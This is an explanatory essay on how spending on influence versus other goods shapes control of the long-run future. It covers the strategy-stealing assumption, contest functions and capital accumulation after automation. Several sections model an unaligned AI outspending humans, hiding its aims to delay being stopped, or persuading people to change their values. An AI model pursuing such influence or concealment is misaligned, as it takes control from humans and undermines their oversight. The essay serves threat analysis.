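# How spending on influence or on other goods changes who controls the long-run future

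## Shares of resources and shares of control

An actor's share of the world's resources now can differ from its share of control over the long-run future. For example, an actor with a tenth of the resources may not end up with a tenth of the control if it also spends on living well or on keeping its people safe while another actor puts everything into gaining control. Economists have long studied versions of how early resources affect later control in work on saving and on conflict, and AI safety researchers now study the same question for a future in which some of the actors are AI systems.

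An *actor* is a person, state, company, AI system or coalition of these that decides how to use a stock of resources. *Influence* is wealth, arms, territory or position that lets an actor affect the long-run future. It is *flexible influence* if its holder can decide later how to use it, as with savings that could pay for a hospital or a warship. *Other goods* are whatever an actor values apart from long-run influence, such as consumption, safety, people's lives or acting on its principles. An actor's *proportional share* is a share of long-run control equal to its starting share of resources.

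For example, suppose Anna owns 4,000 shares in a family firm and Ben owns 6,000, with one vote per share. Each year the firm offers each owner either new shares worth five percent of their holding or the same value in cash. The votes are flexible influence, because neither owner needs to know today what they will want the firm to do in twenty years. Ben spends any cash he takes on school fees and holidays, which are other goods. If both always take the new shares, Anna keeps 40 percent of the votes, which is her proportional share. If Anna always takes the shares and Ben always takes the cash, after nine years she holds about 6,205 shares to his 6,000, which gives her a majority of the votes.

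If both owners take half in shares and half in cash, Anna's stake also stays at 40 percent, because both holdings grow at the same rate. So the benchmark of proportional shares requires only that everyone devote the same fraction of their resources to influence, not that they devote everything to it.

### Ninety-nine copies of one rival

Rivals for the long-run future may have no rules like those that tie shareholders' votes to their shares, and a small, clever actor might outplay a large one. Still, a symmetry argument gives some reason to expect actors' shares of control to be proportional to their shares of resources. Jessica Taylor proved a version of it for an abstract class of games in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*.

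In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action, and the actions and some unknown fact about the world together determine each player's share. No share is negative and the shares always add up to 1, so a larger share for some players means a smaller share for the rest. The game is symmetric if swapping any two players' actions swaps their shares and changes nothing else, so no player has a built-in advantage. A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together, possibly at random.

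Suppose one coalition has 99 percent of the players and a rival coalition has 1 percent. The argument then runs as follows.

1. The large coalition splits into 99 blocks, each exactly as big as the rival.
2. The rival follows some policy, a rule (perhaps a random one) for what each of its members does. Every block adopts the same policy and draws its members' actions independently of the other blocks.
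3. There are now 100 groups of equal size with identical policies. By symmetry each expects the same share, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.
4. The shares add up to 1, so each group expects one hundredth, and the 99 blocks together expect 99 percent.

The large coalition never has to work out the unknown fact, because if the rival has made a shrewd bet about how the world is, all 99 blocks have made the same kind of bet. The coalition also doesn't need better coordination than the rival, because each block only has to coordinate internally, at the scale at which the rival already does. This responds to Taylor's concern that a small group can spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, which would make it hard for the large one to keep a common secret.

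In general, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for a whole number k above 1, can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the shares. In some symmetric games, a majority can do far better. Taylor constructs one in which players pick from a long list of options and those who pick the most popular option split the prize. A majority that secretly agrees on a random option takes nearly all of the prize, because outsiders rarely guess it. So no general strategy can guarantee a minority a worthwhile share.

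The share a coalition can guarantee itself can also be less than proportional to its size. A commenter on the post pointed out that some coalitions with close to two thirds of the players can't get more than half. Suppose five players each choose red or blue, and everyone in the larger colour group pays a dollar into a pot that the smaller group splits equally. Two allies choose one red and one blue. Two of the other three players can do the same, but the third then makes one colour group larger. Whatever the three do, they lose money as a team. If the payoffs are rescaled to shares of 1, these three fifths of the players get at most half of the total. With a 99 to 1 split, the larger coalition divides evenly into blocks the size of the smaller one, so there is no leftover player for the smaller one to exploit.

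Outside such games, copying is harder. Taylor's proof assumes that the rival's policy is known and that any player can perform any action. In the real world, what gains resources depends on an actor's position and what it already has. For example, a plan to dominate shipping through a strait is of little use to a landlocked country. Taylor suggests treating an "action" as a method for turning one's own circumstances into a plan for gathering resources, but adds that it isn't obvious how to interpret a rival's behaviour this way so that someone else could copy it.

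### The strategy-stealing assumption

Applying Taylor's argument to the real world requires a premise that Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to), named the *strategy-stealing assumption* in 2019. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous one to gain about as much flexible influence. Christiano had in mind a world in which humans hold nearly all resources and an unaligned AI holds one percent. If the assumption is true, humans can expect to keep a share of influence roughly proportional to their share of resources.

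The name "strategy-stealing" comes from the theory of two-player board games. In some symmetric games where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a guaranteed win, because the first player could make any opening move and then play that same winning strategy. Neither that argument nor Christiano's involves literally stealing a strategy. Christiano claims only that a matching strategy exists, and the humans might well have a better one, such as acting together to shut the unaligned AI down.

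Christiano had two main reasons for taking the assumption seriously. First, the struggle over the future looks roughly symmetric with respect to resources, because a factory or a data centre serves whoever owns it. Second, people can compete with an unaligned AI even if it wants a very particular outcome in the far future and most people have no settled view of what they want there. A good plan for a distant goal mostly consists of gathering "flexible" resources, meaning things that would be useful for many goals, and people can gather those too and decide later what to use them for.

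The humans in this scenario have capable AI systems that work on their behalf. Otherwise, the unaligned AI would have a cognitive advantage that no amount of land or money could offset. Because the humans' systems can search for good plans as the rival did, the humans don't need to watch the rival and imitate it. This partly addresses the worry about knowing the rival's policy, but it assumes that people have largely solved the alignment problem.

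He offered all this as an approximation. He wrote that one can model influence over the future as a symmetric game "if you squint kinda hard", and he listed eleven ways the assumption might fail. *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021), a post written under the mentorship of the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, argues that even this claims too much. It argues that Taylor's theorems lend the assumption little support, since they cover special games or presuppose knowledge of the other players' strategies. This seems right about the proofs. The assumption is more useful as a baseline. If shares of control drift away from shares of resources, one of its conditions must have failed, and one can try to find out which.

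Four conditions do most of the work.

- **Equal ability.** Each side gets as much influence out of a unit of resources as the other. This fails if, say, it is easier to build AI systems for goals whose achievement is easy to check.
- **Equal willingness to spend.** Each side devotes the same fraction of its resources to influence. People also want to stay alive and enjoy their lives, and an AI system may have no comparable wants.
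- **A fixed total.** Nothing that either side does changes the size of what they are dividing. Threats to destroy things break this condition.
- **Copyable strategies.** Whatever works for one side has a counterpart that is open to the other.

The cases that follow mainly relax the assumptions of equal willingness to spend and a fixed total. Equal willingness is especially doubtful because, where actors multiply, selection can make them differ in how willing they are. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models a population of AI systems in which variants that keep more resources for themselves spread at the expense of variants that keep fewer. Alignment with humans then lasts only as long as misalignment reliably puts variants at a disadvantage, whether because monitors catch them, developers retire them or customers leave them. The result depends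 on the assumption about which variants spread, but where it holds, a population that began with equal willingness to give things up would not keep it without enforcement.

### From effort to shares

To say how much an unequal willingness to spend matters, one needs a rule that turns spending into shares. Economists use contest functions for this, which Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, describe as giving each contestant's chances of winning and losing as a function of effort. Their applications run from sports to war. The simplest rule is effort divided by total effort:

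$$p_1 = \frac{C_1}{C_1 + C_2}$$

Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ are what the two sides put into the contest. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, notes that $p_1$ can be read as either the first side's probability of winning the whole prize or its share of a divided prize. For the long-run future, a 40 percent chance of everything is very different from a certain 40 percent, even though the expected share is the same. Taylor's theorem is also about expected shares, so it allows for either reading.

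Suppose actor A has 40 units of resources and actor B has 60. If both spend everything on the contest for control, A gets 40/100 of the control, the same as its share of resources. If both spend half, A gets 20/50, which is still 40 percent. But if A spends everything and B puts half of its resources into homes and hospitals, A gets 40/(40 + 30), or about 57 percent, even though B started with 50 percent more resources.

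How large the swing is depends on the form of the rule. The more general version raises each side's effort to a power $m$:

$$p_1 = \frac{C_1^m}{C_1^m + C_2^m}$$

*Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls the contest "rich-rewarding" when the exponent is above 1 and "poor-rewarding" when it is below 1. For A and B the formula gives these shares to A:

| Exponent $m$ | Both spend everything | A spends everything, B spends half |
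|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 54% |
| 1 | 40% | 57% |
| 2 | 31% | 64% |
| very large | near 0% | near 100% |

When two unequal sides both spend everything, their shares of control are proportional to their resources only if the exponent is exactly 1. A high exponent helps whichever side spends more, so it helps B while B is committed but hurts B if it holds back. The bottom row is the extreme case, in which the larger force always wins.

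Taylor's blocks behave differently. With many contestants, each one's share is its spending raised to the exponent, divided by the sum of that term for all contestants. If 99 blocks and one rival each spend one unit, each gets 1 percent at any exponent, so the blocks together get 99 percent. If the 99 blocks pool their spending, they get 99.99 percent at an exponent of 2 but only about 91 percent at 0.5. The large side therefore does better by staying split up in a poor-rewarding contest, where the exponent is below 1.

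These formulas treat the two sides alike, but the sides often differ. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, add a weight that favours one side when both have equal arms, with the defender as their main example. In the case where B spends half, suppose B is defending and each unit of its effort counts three times as much as one of A's. A's share is then 40/(40 + 90), or about 31 percent. This advantage more than offsets the influence B gave up by spending on homes and hospitals.

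Under the ratio rule, a side that spends nothing loses everything to any opponent that spends something. Hirshleifer thought this fitted an open battlefield with full information. Where there are refuges, or where the victor tires, he preferred a rule based on the difference between the two efforts, under which even a side that spends nothing keeps something. In his example, the two sides fight equally well, but the prize is worth 400 to one and 100 to the other, and each funds its own effort. Under the difference rule, the side that values the prize more spends about 66 and takes 93 percent, while the other does best to spend nothing and keeps 7 percent. Under the simple ratio rule, the same valuations lead to a split of 80 to 20, because each side ends up spending in proportion to what the prize is worth to it.

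## An AI with one percent of the world's resources

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano lists ways the assumption could fail. In one, an unaligned AI with 1 percent of the world's resources spends everything on influencing the future, while humans spend a tenth of their 99 percent on that and the rest on other goods. Christiano thought it wouldn't be too surprising if the AI then ended up with 10 percent of the influence instead of 1 percent.

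The AI here is an *influence-only actor*: it spends everything on long-run influence and values nothing that it would have to give up for it. Christiano gave no formula, but the ratio rule comes close to his figure. Let $a$ be the AI's share of resources, $s$ the fraction of its resources that the AI spends on influence, and $h$ the fraction that humans spend. Then

$$\text{AI's share of control} = \frac{a s}{a s + (1-a) h}$$

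With $a = 0.01$, $s = 1$ and $h = 0.1$, the AI puts in 0.01 and humans put in 0.099, so the AI's share is 0.01/0.109, or about 9.2 percent. This calculation and the ones below illustrate the formula and are not estimates of what would happen.

The answer depends heavily on $h$:

| Fraction humans spend on influence | AI's share of control |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 25% | 4% |
| 10% | 9% |
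| 5% | 17% |
| 2% | 34% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

The AI's odds start at 1 to 99, and the difference in spending multiplies them by $s/h$. A multiplier of ten gives odds of 10 to 99. The multiplier doesn't depend on what the AI owns, but it adds far more to a middling actor's share of control than to a tiny one's. With a multiplier of ten, an AI with 0.1 percent of resources would get about 1 percent of the control, while an AI with 10 percent would get about 53 percent.

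Humans don't necessarily do badly in the original example. They keep 90 percent of their resources for other goods and still get 91 percent of the control. If they spent half of their resources on influence instead of a tenth, their share would rise to 98 percent, but many people would reasonably decline to give up another 40 percent of their resources for about seven percentage points of control.

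The example is less reassuring under other contest rules. The table below varies the exponent on each side's spending and whether the humans pool their spending or compete as 99 separate blocks, each as rich as the AI. In both cases the humans spend a tenth of their resources.

| Exponent | AI's share if humans pool | AI's share against 99 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 3% |
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
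| 2 | 1% | 50% |

With an exponent of 2, concentrated effort counts for more. The AI spends about a tenth as much as all humans together but ten times as much as any one block, which is enough to give it half of the control. Taylor's 99 blocks were safe at any exponent because each spent as much as its rival. Once each block holds back its spending, the large side may need to pool its efforts.

The AI also might not spend everything on influence. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* considers AI systems with wants that their developers could satisfy with few resources. If the AI in Christiano's example spent a fifth of its resources on such wants, its share of control would fall to about 7.5 percent. If the developers then satisfied those wants for free, the AI could put that fifth back into influence and return to 9.2 percent. Redwood Research acknowledges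 the drawback that an AI that also wants to disempower its developers could, once its other wants were satisfied, concentrate entirely on doing so. Satisfying these wants is more promising when they are the main way the AI departs from what its developers intended.

### Why the advantage might appear only once

Christiano called this a "one-time advantage" that doesn't change the basic dynamics of strategy-stealing. He suggested looking only at the part of everyone's preferences that concerns the long term. If the world has 100 units of resources, 10.9 of them go towards the long-run future, and the AI has 1 of those 10.9. Humans can use their 9.9 units in whatever way the AI uses its 1, so the symmetry argument applies to the 10.9 units from then on, and the AI's share of them stays at 9.2 percent.

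Suppose humans put their 9.9 units into a fund and live on the other 89.1. If the fund and the AI's holdings both grow by 5 percent a year, each is about 11.5 times as large after fifty years, and the AI still has 9.2 percent of the two combined.

This only works if people take nothing out of the fund. If they live on some of the returns each year, the fund grows more slowly than the AI's holdings, and the gap compounds. The fund also has to earn as much as the AI does, which it may not if people rule out some profitable methods on principle or have to pay to protect themselves from threats. Later generations have to care about the long run as much as the generation that set up the fund. And the AI must not be able to use what it has already won to take the rest.

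If these conditions fail, the advantage can recur quickly. Suppose each side's share of control after the first contest becomes its share of resources in a second, and humans again spend only a tenth of their resources on influence. The ratio of the AI's share to the humans' share rises tenfold each time, so the AI has 9 percent after one contest, 50 percent after two and 91 percent after three. Much therefore depends on whether people decide once how much to set aside for the future or are repeatedly tempted to spend it. Christiano's claim is plausible if they decide once, but saving by people and governments looks more like a repeated decision, since each new budget is a chance to spend what an earlier one set aside.

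### Whether people would regret spending so little

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI alignment, commented on Christiano's post that this treatment of long-term preferences was "too glib". Dai wasn't sure the advantage would be one-time. Even if it was, he argued, people could lose much of the universe's potential value if their long-term preferences are in some sense right, so that on reflection they would wish they had given the long term much more weight.

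If we consider only long-term preferences, we treat people's present spending as a fair measure of how much they care about the future. If humans spend a tenth of their resources on influence because that is what the future is worth to them, they give up the 9.2 percent of control that goes to the AI in exchange for things they want more. But suppose they would have chosen to spend half after careful thought. The AI would then have got only 2 percent, so humans lose the other seven points by mistake. People who spend 1 percent but would have spent half on reflection lose much more, about 48 percentage points of control.

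Christiano replied that he was worried about people who don't understand or care about the long-term future, and about AI giving them new ways to mess it up. He was most worried that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. He considered this another failure of strategy-stealing, one that probably belonged in the post.

Giving resources to the AI is much worse than not competing with it. Suppose the owners of 5 of the humans' 99 units stop competing and spend everything on other goods, while the remaining humans still spend a tenth of their resources on influence. The AI's share rises only from 9.2 to 9.6 percent. If those owners instead give their 5 units to the AI, it has 6 units to spend against the remaining humans' 9.4, and its share rises to 39 percent. The owners had been spending most of the 5 units on other goods, but the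 AI spends all of them on influence, in competition with the humans. An owner could do this unintentionally, for example by letting an AI system run a business when nobody has checked what the system is aiming for.

Dai also worried more generally about the *corrigible* AI systems Christiano hoped to build, which roughly means systems that keep their users in control and accept correction. Dai argued that if such a system defers to its users' short-term preferences, it will also respect their mistakes, and unaligned AI systems will exploit those mistakes. Christiano answered that he had in mind a preference something like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want," rather than one as narrow as an instruction to start a car company.

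If people give their AI systems that instruction, being short-sighted about everything else may not matter much, because the systems do the planning. But Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier writing described much narrower aims, such as scheduling an appointment without inconveniencing anyone. Christiano explained that those examples came from a step in training rather than from the system people would finally use, and that by preferences he meant what people would want on reflection. Another commenter objected that people often change their minds when they reflect, so a system that acts on their considered wishes may well displease them now.

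The one-percent example shows the practical difficulty. Suppose people want to spend a tenth of their resources on influence but would, on reflection, prefer to spend half. If a system obeys their present wishes, the AI ends up with 9.2 percent of the influence. If the system instead moves another 40 percent of their resources into influence, it overrides them on a very large decision. As a middle course, it could advise them to spend more, but the result would then depend on whether they followed the advice.

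### Stopping the AI instead of matching it

Humans in the example also have options that the AI lacks. Christiano noted that a majority can copy a minority's strategies, but a minority can't always copy a majority's. For example, doing business mainly with people who share your values works better if those values are common. A majority can also stop a minority. It might shut the AI down, confiscate what it owns, or reduce its advantage by taxing savers. If humans can do this, it matters much less that they spend only a tenth on influence, because they no longer need to outspend the AI everywhere it competes.

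To stop the AI, humans have to know that it is unaligned and what it controls, and they have to agree on what to do before it becomes too strong or finds a way to threaten them. An AI that hides its aims can delay all of this. Humans also face a free-rider problem. The 9.2 percent of control at stake, divided among 99 blocks of humans, comes to less than a tenth of a percentage point each, so each block would rather another block spent the resources to stop the AI. A government that can tax everyone for this purpose solves the problem within its borders, but the AI may hold resources in many countries.

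Another reason Christiano expected other preferences to have a modest effect is that people's short-term preferences may be mostly compatible with defending themselves and acquiring resources. Someone who wants a comfortable life also has reason to want reliable electricity, secure computers and protection from disease, which all make people harder to overpower. Suppose humans deliberately spend a tenth of their resources on influence, and a quarter of their other spending is just as useful for gaining it. Then $h$ is about 33 percent, and the AI's share is 3 percent rather than 9.

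This seems right for much spending, but probably not all of it. A holiday may restore a worker's energy without doing much to secure the long-run future. The overlap also depends on the kind of contest. A wealthy population with good hospitals has an advantage in a long economic competition but might still lose a race in which the first to act wins.

### What humans spend now

No official statistic measures spending on long-run influence, so the real value of $h$ is unknown. The two obvious substitutes are investment and military spending. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) reports that world investment was 25.8 percent of output in 2025 and projects 25.9 percent for 2026. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, puts world military spending in 2025 at a record $2,887 billion, or 2.5 percent of output.

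If all investment counted as spending on influence and nothing else did, an AI with 1 percent of resources that spent all of them on influence would get about 4 percent of the control. If only military spending counted, it would get about 29 percent. Investment and military spending are measured here as shares of a year's output, whereas $h$ in Christiano's example is a share of everything people own. Neither figure is a forecast, but they show how much the AI's share of control depends on what counts as spending on influence.

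Investment is too broad a measure in some ways. Economists call it gross capital formation, which the World Bank's *Metadata Glossary* defines as acquisitions, minus disposals, of produced assets for fixed capital, inventories or valuables. A longer definition on the data site Alphacast lists fences, drains, schools, hospitals and private homes among the fixed assets, but a family that builds a house mostly wants somewhere to live. The economic analysis firm FocusEconomics explains that "gross" means wear and tear is not deducted, so replacing a worn-out machine counts as investment even though it leaves the owner no better placed than before.

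In other ways, investment is too narrow a measure of spending on influence. FocusEconomics notes that it leaves out financial investments. If an AI system bought a controlling stake in an existing company, it would gain a good deal of influence, but the purchase itself would add nothing to world investment. Investment also leaves out most spending on teachers' salaries and political campaigns, both of which can affect who runs a country decades later.

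Military spending is closer to a contest for control, but humans direct much of it against each other. Russia and Ukraine, which were at war with each other, spent an estimated 7.5 percent and 40 percent of their output on their militaries in 2025. SIPRI also reports that long-standing tensions between Morocco and Algeria largely drive both countries' military spending. These forces would help humans against an unaligned AI only if governments could redirect them, and many weapons would be of little use against software running in data centres in several countries.

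Ukraine's figures also show that a society can change how much it spends. SIPRI puts Ukraine's military spending at 3.7 percent of output in 2016, so the share had risen more than tenfold by 2025. People who recognise a serious threat may spend more than they did in peacetime. If humans in Christiano's example raised $h$ from 10 to 40 percent, the AI's share would fall to about 2.5 percent. But an AI that gains influence through ordinary purchases and contracts might never cause the alarm that an invading army caused in Ukraine.

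### Gaining influence by changing what people want

An AI with unusual values might not need to outspend anyone. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, argues in *Partial value takeover without world takeover* (2024) that such an AI could change human values a little without taking over the world. Tastes already shift a great deal, for example from opera and delicate etiquette in one period to rock and roll in another. Grace imagines that someone who wants red vertical stripes near the letter X could design a logo with that pattern, attach it to a popular cause and let other people spread it. An AI system that talks to billions of people every day would have many more opportunities.

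In Christiano's example, persuasion could redirect human spending toward the AI's goals without changing who owns the resources. Humans put 9.9 of their 99 units into influence. If the AI persuaded people to use a tenth of that for its own ends, while using few of its own resources, its share of control would rise from about 9 to 18 percent. It might be easier to persuade people to redirect the other 89.1 units, since people change fashions more readily than plans for the distant future.

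Grace thinks that an actor somewhere between her own level of power and the ability to take over the world would probably do better to promote its values openly than to hide them until it could seize everything, as people often assume an unaligned AI would. Taking over 1 percent of the world might yield something like 1 percent of the future in expectation, so there is no obvious bonus for taking all of it. An actor with a small share may lose it in a long struggle, but it also has some chance of ending up with everything. Grace wasn't sure whether that chance is above or below 1 percent, but it would be well below under a contest rule that strongly favours the larger side.

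If Grace is right, people would have more warning, because an AI that campaigns for its values is easier to notice than one that lies in wait. They might also face powerful attempts to change their values well before any AI could take over by force. Grace, who said she hadn't thought all this through at length, didn't assume the result would be bad. If people enjoy talking to each other and an AI gradually changes their symbols to suit its tastes, both sides may be better off. A commenter on her post thought this depends on how much the AI wants. People would lose little if it wanted red stripes on logos, but a lot if it wanted them to spend all their time making stripes.

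## Owners who save everything after full automation

The AI's advantage in the one-percent example can compound if owners decide every year how much of their income to reinvest. Christiano examined this in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014), five years before he wrote about strategy-stealing. He starts from a deliberately naive model in which this year's resources produce next year's, and whoever controls the old resources also controls the new ones.

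If every owner in this model reinvests everything, the world gets richer and all the shares stay the same. If some owners consume part of their income, their share shrinks each year until very patient owners hold almost everything. The distribution then stops changing unless some of those owners become less patient. Christiano preferred to speak of values instead of owners, since one person can have several. For example, a woman might save partly for a house and partly for a cause that she hopes will outlive her. Once she buys the house, only the money for the cause can keep growing.

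### Why patient owners don't already hold everything

Christiano thought the model was plainly wrong about the world so far, in which long-term investors don't dominate the economy. He attributed most of the error to people being the most important resource, and nobody who controls resources today can control the next generation. If 1 percent of people share your values, you can't count on 1 percent of their children sharing them. You will also die and leave your money to managers whose values differ a little from yours. Governments may tax or confiscate a large fortune. Most of the world's income goes to workers, so an owner of 1 percent of all capital earns only about 0.3 percent of world output.

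Wages alone explain much of why patient owners haven't taken over. Suppose capital earns 30 percent of world income, and someone who owns 1 percent of the world's capital reinvests everything it earns. This owner adds 0.3 percent of world income to their capital each year. To keep the owner's share from growing, everyone else has to add 99 times as much, which is about 30 percent of their income. The world invests about 26 percent of its output, which is nearly enough. If machines did all the work and wages vanished, the same owner would earn 1 percent of world income, and everyone else would have to reinvest all of their income to keep the owner's share from growing.

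Christiano argued that machine labour could reverse the other reasons too. Owners could probably, in time, decide what their machines value. A machine manager could share its predecessor's aims exactly and stay in charge indefinitely. If machines gained political representation, they might also resist redistribution that came at the expense of the values they shared with their owners. The last suggestion seems the weakest, because it depends on people choosing to give machines representation, which they may never do.

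Christiano responded to the objection that owners never capture everything their resources produce, because accidents destroy some of it and lucky strangers pick up some of the rest. He argued that accidents only lower the growth rate. In a world of machine labour, the lucky strangers are another kind of capital, and someone with 1 percent of the world's resources can own 1 percent of them.

He found the whole argument plausible but "very far from certain". If it is right, the distribution of resources soon after human-level AI arrives could last a very long time. But if owners can't reliably decide what their machines value, some of the influence those resources give them may pass to the machines.

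### How quickly a saver catches up

Suppose two owners live entirely on income from capital, which pays a return $r$ each year. The first has a *saving rate* of $s$, meaning that it reinvests a fraction $s$ of its income and consumes the rest. The second has a saving rate of $h$. Their fortunes grow at the rates $sr$ and $hr$, so the ratio between them after $t$ years is

$$\frac{W_1(t)}{W_2(t)} = \frac{W_1(0)}{W_2(0)}\, e^{(s-h)rt}$$

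If the first owner starts with 1 unit and the second with 99, their holdings become equal when $e^{(s-h)rt}$ reaches 99, which takes $4.6/((s-h)r)$ years. With a return of 10 percent, an owner that saves everything catches up with one that saves a tenth after about 51 years. The table is an illustration, not a forecast, and it covers a wide range of returns because the return could be much higher if machines can build more machines.

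| Large owner's saving rate | Return of 5% | 10% | 30% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 102 years | 51 years | 17 years | 5 years |
| 50% | 184 years | 92 years | 31 years | 9 years |
| 90% | 919 years | 459 years | 153 years | 46 years |

The saver's share keeps growing after parity. In the case where parity takes 51 years, the saver has 99 percent of the total after another 51 years.

The large owner's fortune still grows, from 99 units to about 165 by the time the saver catches up. By then, the large owner has also spent almost 600 units on other goods, while the saver has spent nothing. An owner who mainly wants to live well might reasonably prefer the large owner's position, even knowing that the saver would eventually win control.

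The formula also assumes that both owners earn the same return. If the saver earns only 5 percent, while the large owner earns 10 percent and saves half of it, both fortunes grow by 5 percent a year and the saver never gains on the large owner.

### The most patient household

In a much older result from economics, patient people end up with everything even though returns fall as capital accumulates. The outcome therefore doesn't require a constant return, an assumption that may seem too favorable to savers.

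The mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that the most patient household would eventually own all capital. Becker (1980) proved this formally in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*. Each household's *discount factor* is how much it values consumption next year relative to the same consumption this year. A household that saves one more unit at interest rate $r$ gets back $1 + r$ units next year, so it wants to build up wealth as long as its discount factor times $1 + r$ is greater than 1.

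Suppose one household has a discount factor of 0.97 and another has 0.95. The first wants to save more whenever the return is above 3.1 percent, and the second only when it is above 5.3 percent. At high returns, both build up capital, and their saving drives the return down. Once it drops below 5.3 percent, the less patient household starts to run down its capital while the other keeps saving. The economy settles at a return of 3.1 percent, with the more patient household owning everything. The falling return limits the size of the total fortune but doesn't protect the less patient household's share.

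The two households differ only slightly in patience. Both like to consume, and one discounts the future by two percentage points more than the other. An actor who cared only about influence would be more extreme than either.

According to Hayashi, an economist who studies how patience can change, households divide into two classes if the return stays constant instead. The wealth of one class grows without limit, while that of the other shrinks to zero or to what it needs for subsistence. In Becker's model, people who lose all their capital can still live on wages, but after full automation they might have no wages.

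Becker's proof assumes that every household is too small to affect the return on capital, which is odd for a household that ends up owning all of it. Such an owner might invest less to keep the return high, and this could let others own some of the capital. An influence-only actor would have less reason to do this if it cared more about its share of the capital than about its income.

The arrival of new people can also prevent wealth from becoming completely concentrated. Bouché and Pakhnin's *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* models an economy where people keep arriving with no capital. In some cases the most patient still own everything, but in others less patient people hold some capital too. However, the newcomers have to save from wages, so their arrival would do little to prevent concentration if machines did all the work.

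### How much risk to take

An owner who saves everything can still lose share of total wealth to a rival who invests better. Economists study this as *market selection*, the idea that traders with accurate beliefs gradually take wealth from traders with inaccurate ones. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) explains that better-informed traders make money when events they think likely happen, and those events happen more often than the other traders expected.

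Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, worked out when this holds. In an economy with *complete markets*, where people can trade claims on every possible event, patience and beliefs alone determine who survives. Among equally patient people, those who learn from evidence and whose initial beliefs didn't rule out the truth have an advantage. With incomplete markets, these results can fail, and people's tastes, including attitudes to risk, can determine who survives.

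"Survive" has a technical meaning in this literature. In *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011), an investor survives if its share of total consumption has some chance of staying above zero in the long run. By this definition, an owner that consumed nothing would fail to survive even if it owned the whole world. To determine who controls the future, one has to measure shares of wealth instead.

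Small errors can be enough to lose that wealth. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* considers investors who learn by trial and error until their average shortfall against the best fixed strategy in hindsight disappears. Such an investor's share of wealth can still tend to zero, because the total shortfall, which determines how far the investor has fallen behind, can keep growing while the average shrinks.

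Owners still have to decide how much to bet on their beliefs. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, derived a rule for this in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), which considers a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable communication line. The *Kelly rule* is to choose the stake that makes the gambler's money grow fastest in the long run, which is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth.

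Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and you can bet on it at even money. If you stake a fraction $f$ of your wealth on heads, your long-run growth rate per bet is

$$g(f) = 0.6 \ln(1+f) + 0.4 \ln(1-f)$$

This is highest when $f$ is 0.2, so the rule is to stake a fifth of your wealth each time. *The Kelly Criterion*, an online tutorial, imagines starting with $100 and betting 300 times. Staking $1 each time brings an expected profit of $60. Here is what you would end up with if you staked a constant fraction and got the typical result of 180 heads and 120 tails:

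| Fraction staked | Final wealth |
|---|---|
| 10% | $9,100 |
| 20% | $42,000 |
| 40% | $48 |
| 50% | less than 1 cent |
| 100% | nothing |

Staking everything on every bet gives the highest expected wealth, because the tiny chance of winning all 300 bets comes with an enormous fortune. But that fortune is of little use to an actor that wants a share of control, because a share can't exceed 100 percent. Owning a trillion times as much as everyone else is hardly better than owning a thousand times as much.

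An actor that aims at a large share of wealth in the long run has little choice about how much risk to take. *Survival investment strategies in a continuous-time market model with competition* (2018) proves that, in a model market, every strategy that survives comes close to one particular strategy in the long run, and that an investor who uses a surviving strategy achieves the highest long-run growth of anyone in the market. Ordinary people often prefer safer investments because they would suffer if they lost their savings. This caution is another way of spending on other goods, and it can reduce their influence even if they save as much as their rivals.

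In the model of *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), however, market selection fails because new investors keep arriving. People who became rich by being right in the past set today's prices, because those who are right about the present have not yet become rich.

### Capital in the 22nd century

Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford University, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied these ideas to AI in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). They began with the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow over generations unless redistribution or a shock such as a major war interrupts it. Piketty pointed out that the rich save more than the poor and also earn higher returns.

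Trammell and Patel think Piketty was probably wrong about the past. Someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as hammers accumulate, the return on them falls and the wages of people who can use them rise. If robots can swing the hammers, this correction disappears. Capital's share of income, historically between 20 and 40 percent in rich countries, would then rise towards 100 percent, and income would become at least as unequal as capital ownership.

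Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and probably above 0.9 for shares in public companies. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality after full automation might settle at a level like 0.95 if everyone had the same saving rate, return and tax rate and nobody's wealth suffered a shock. If some people persistently saved more than others, inequality would keep rising.

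On their account, nearly everything would eventually belong to those who start out richest, save the most, invest roughly according to the Kelly criterion and can commit themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. They advise anyone who wants a lasting share but isn't already among the richest to take unusually large risks. Such a person will probably go bankrupt, but has little hope of catching up otherwise.

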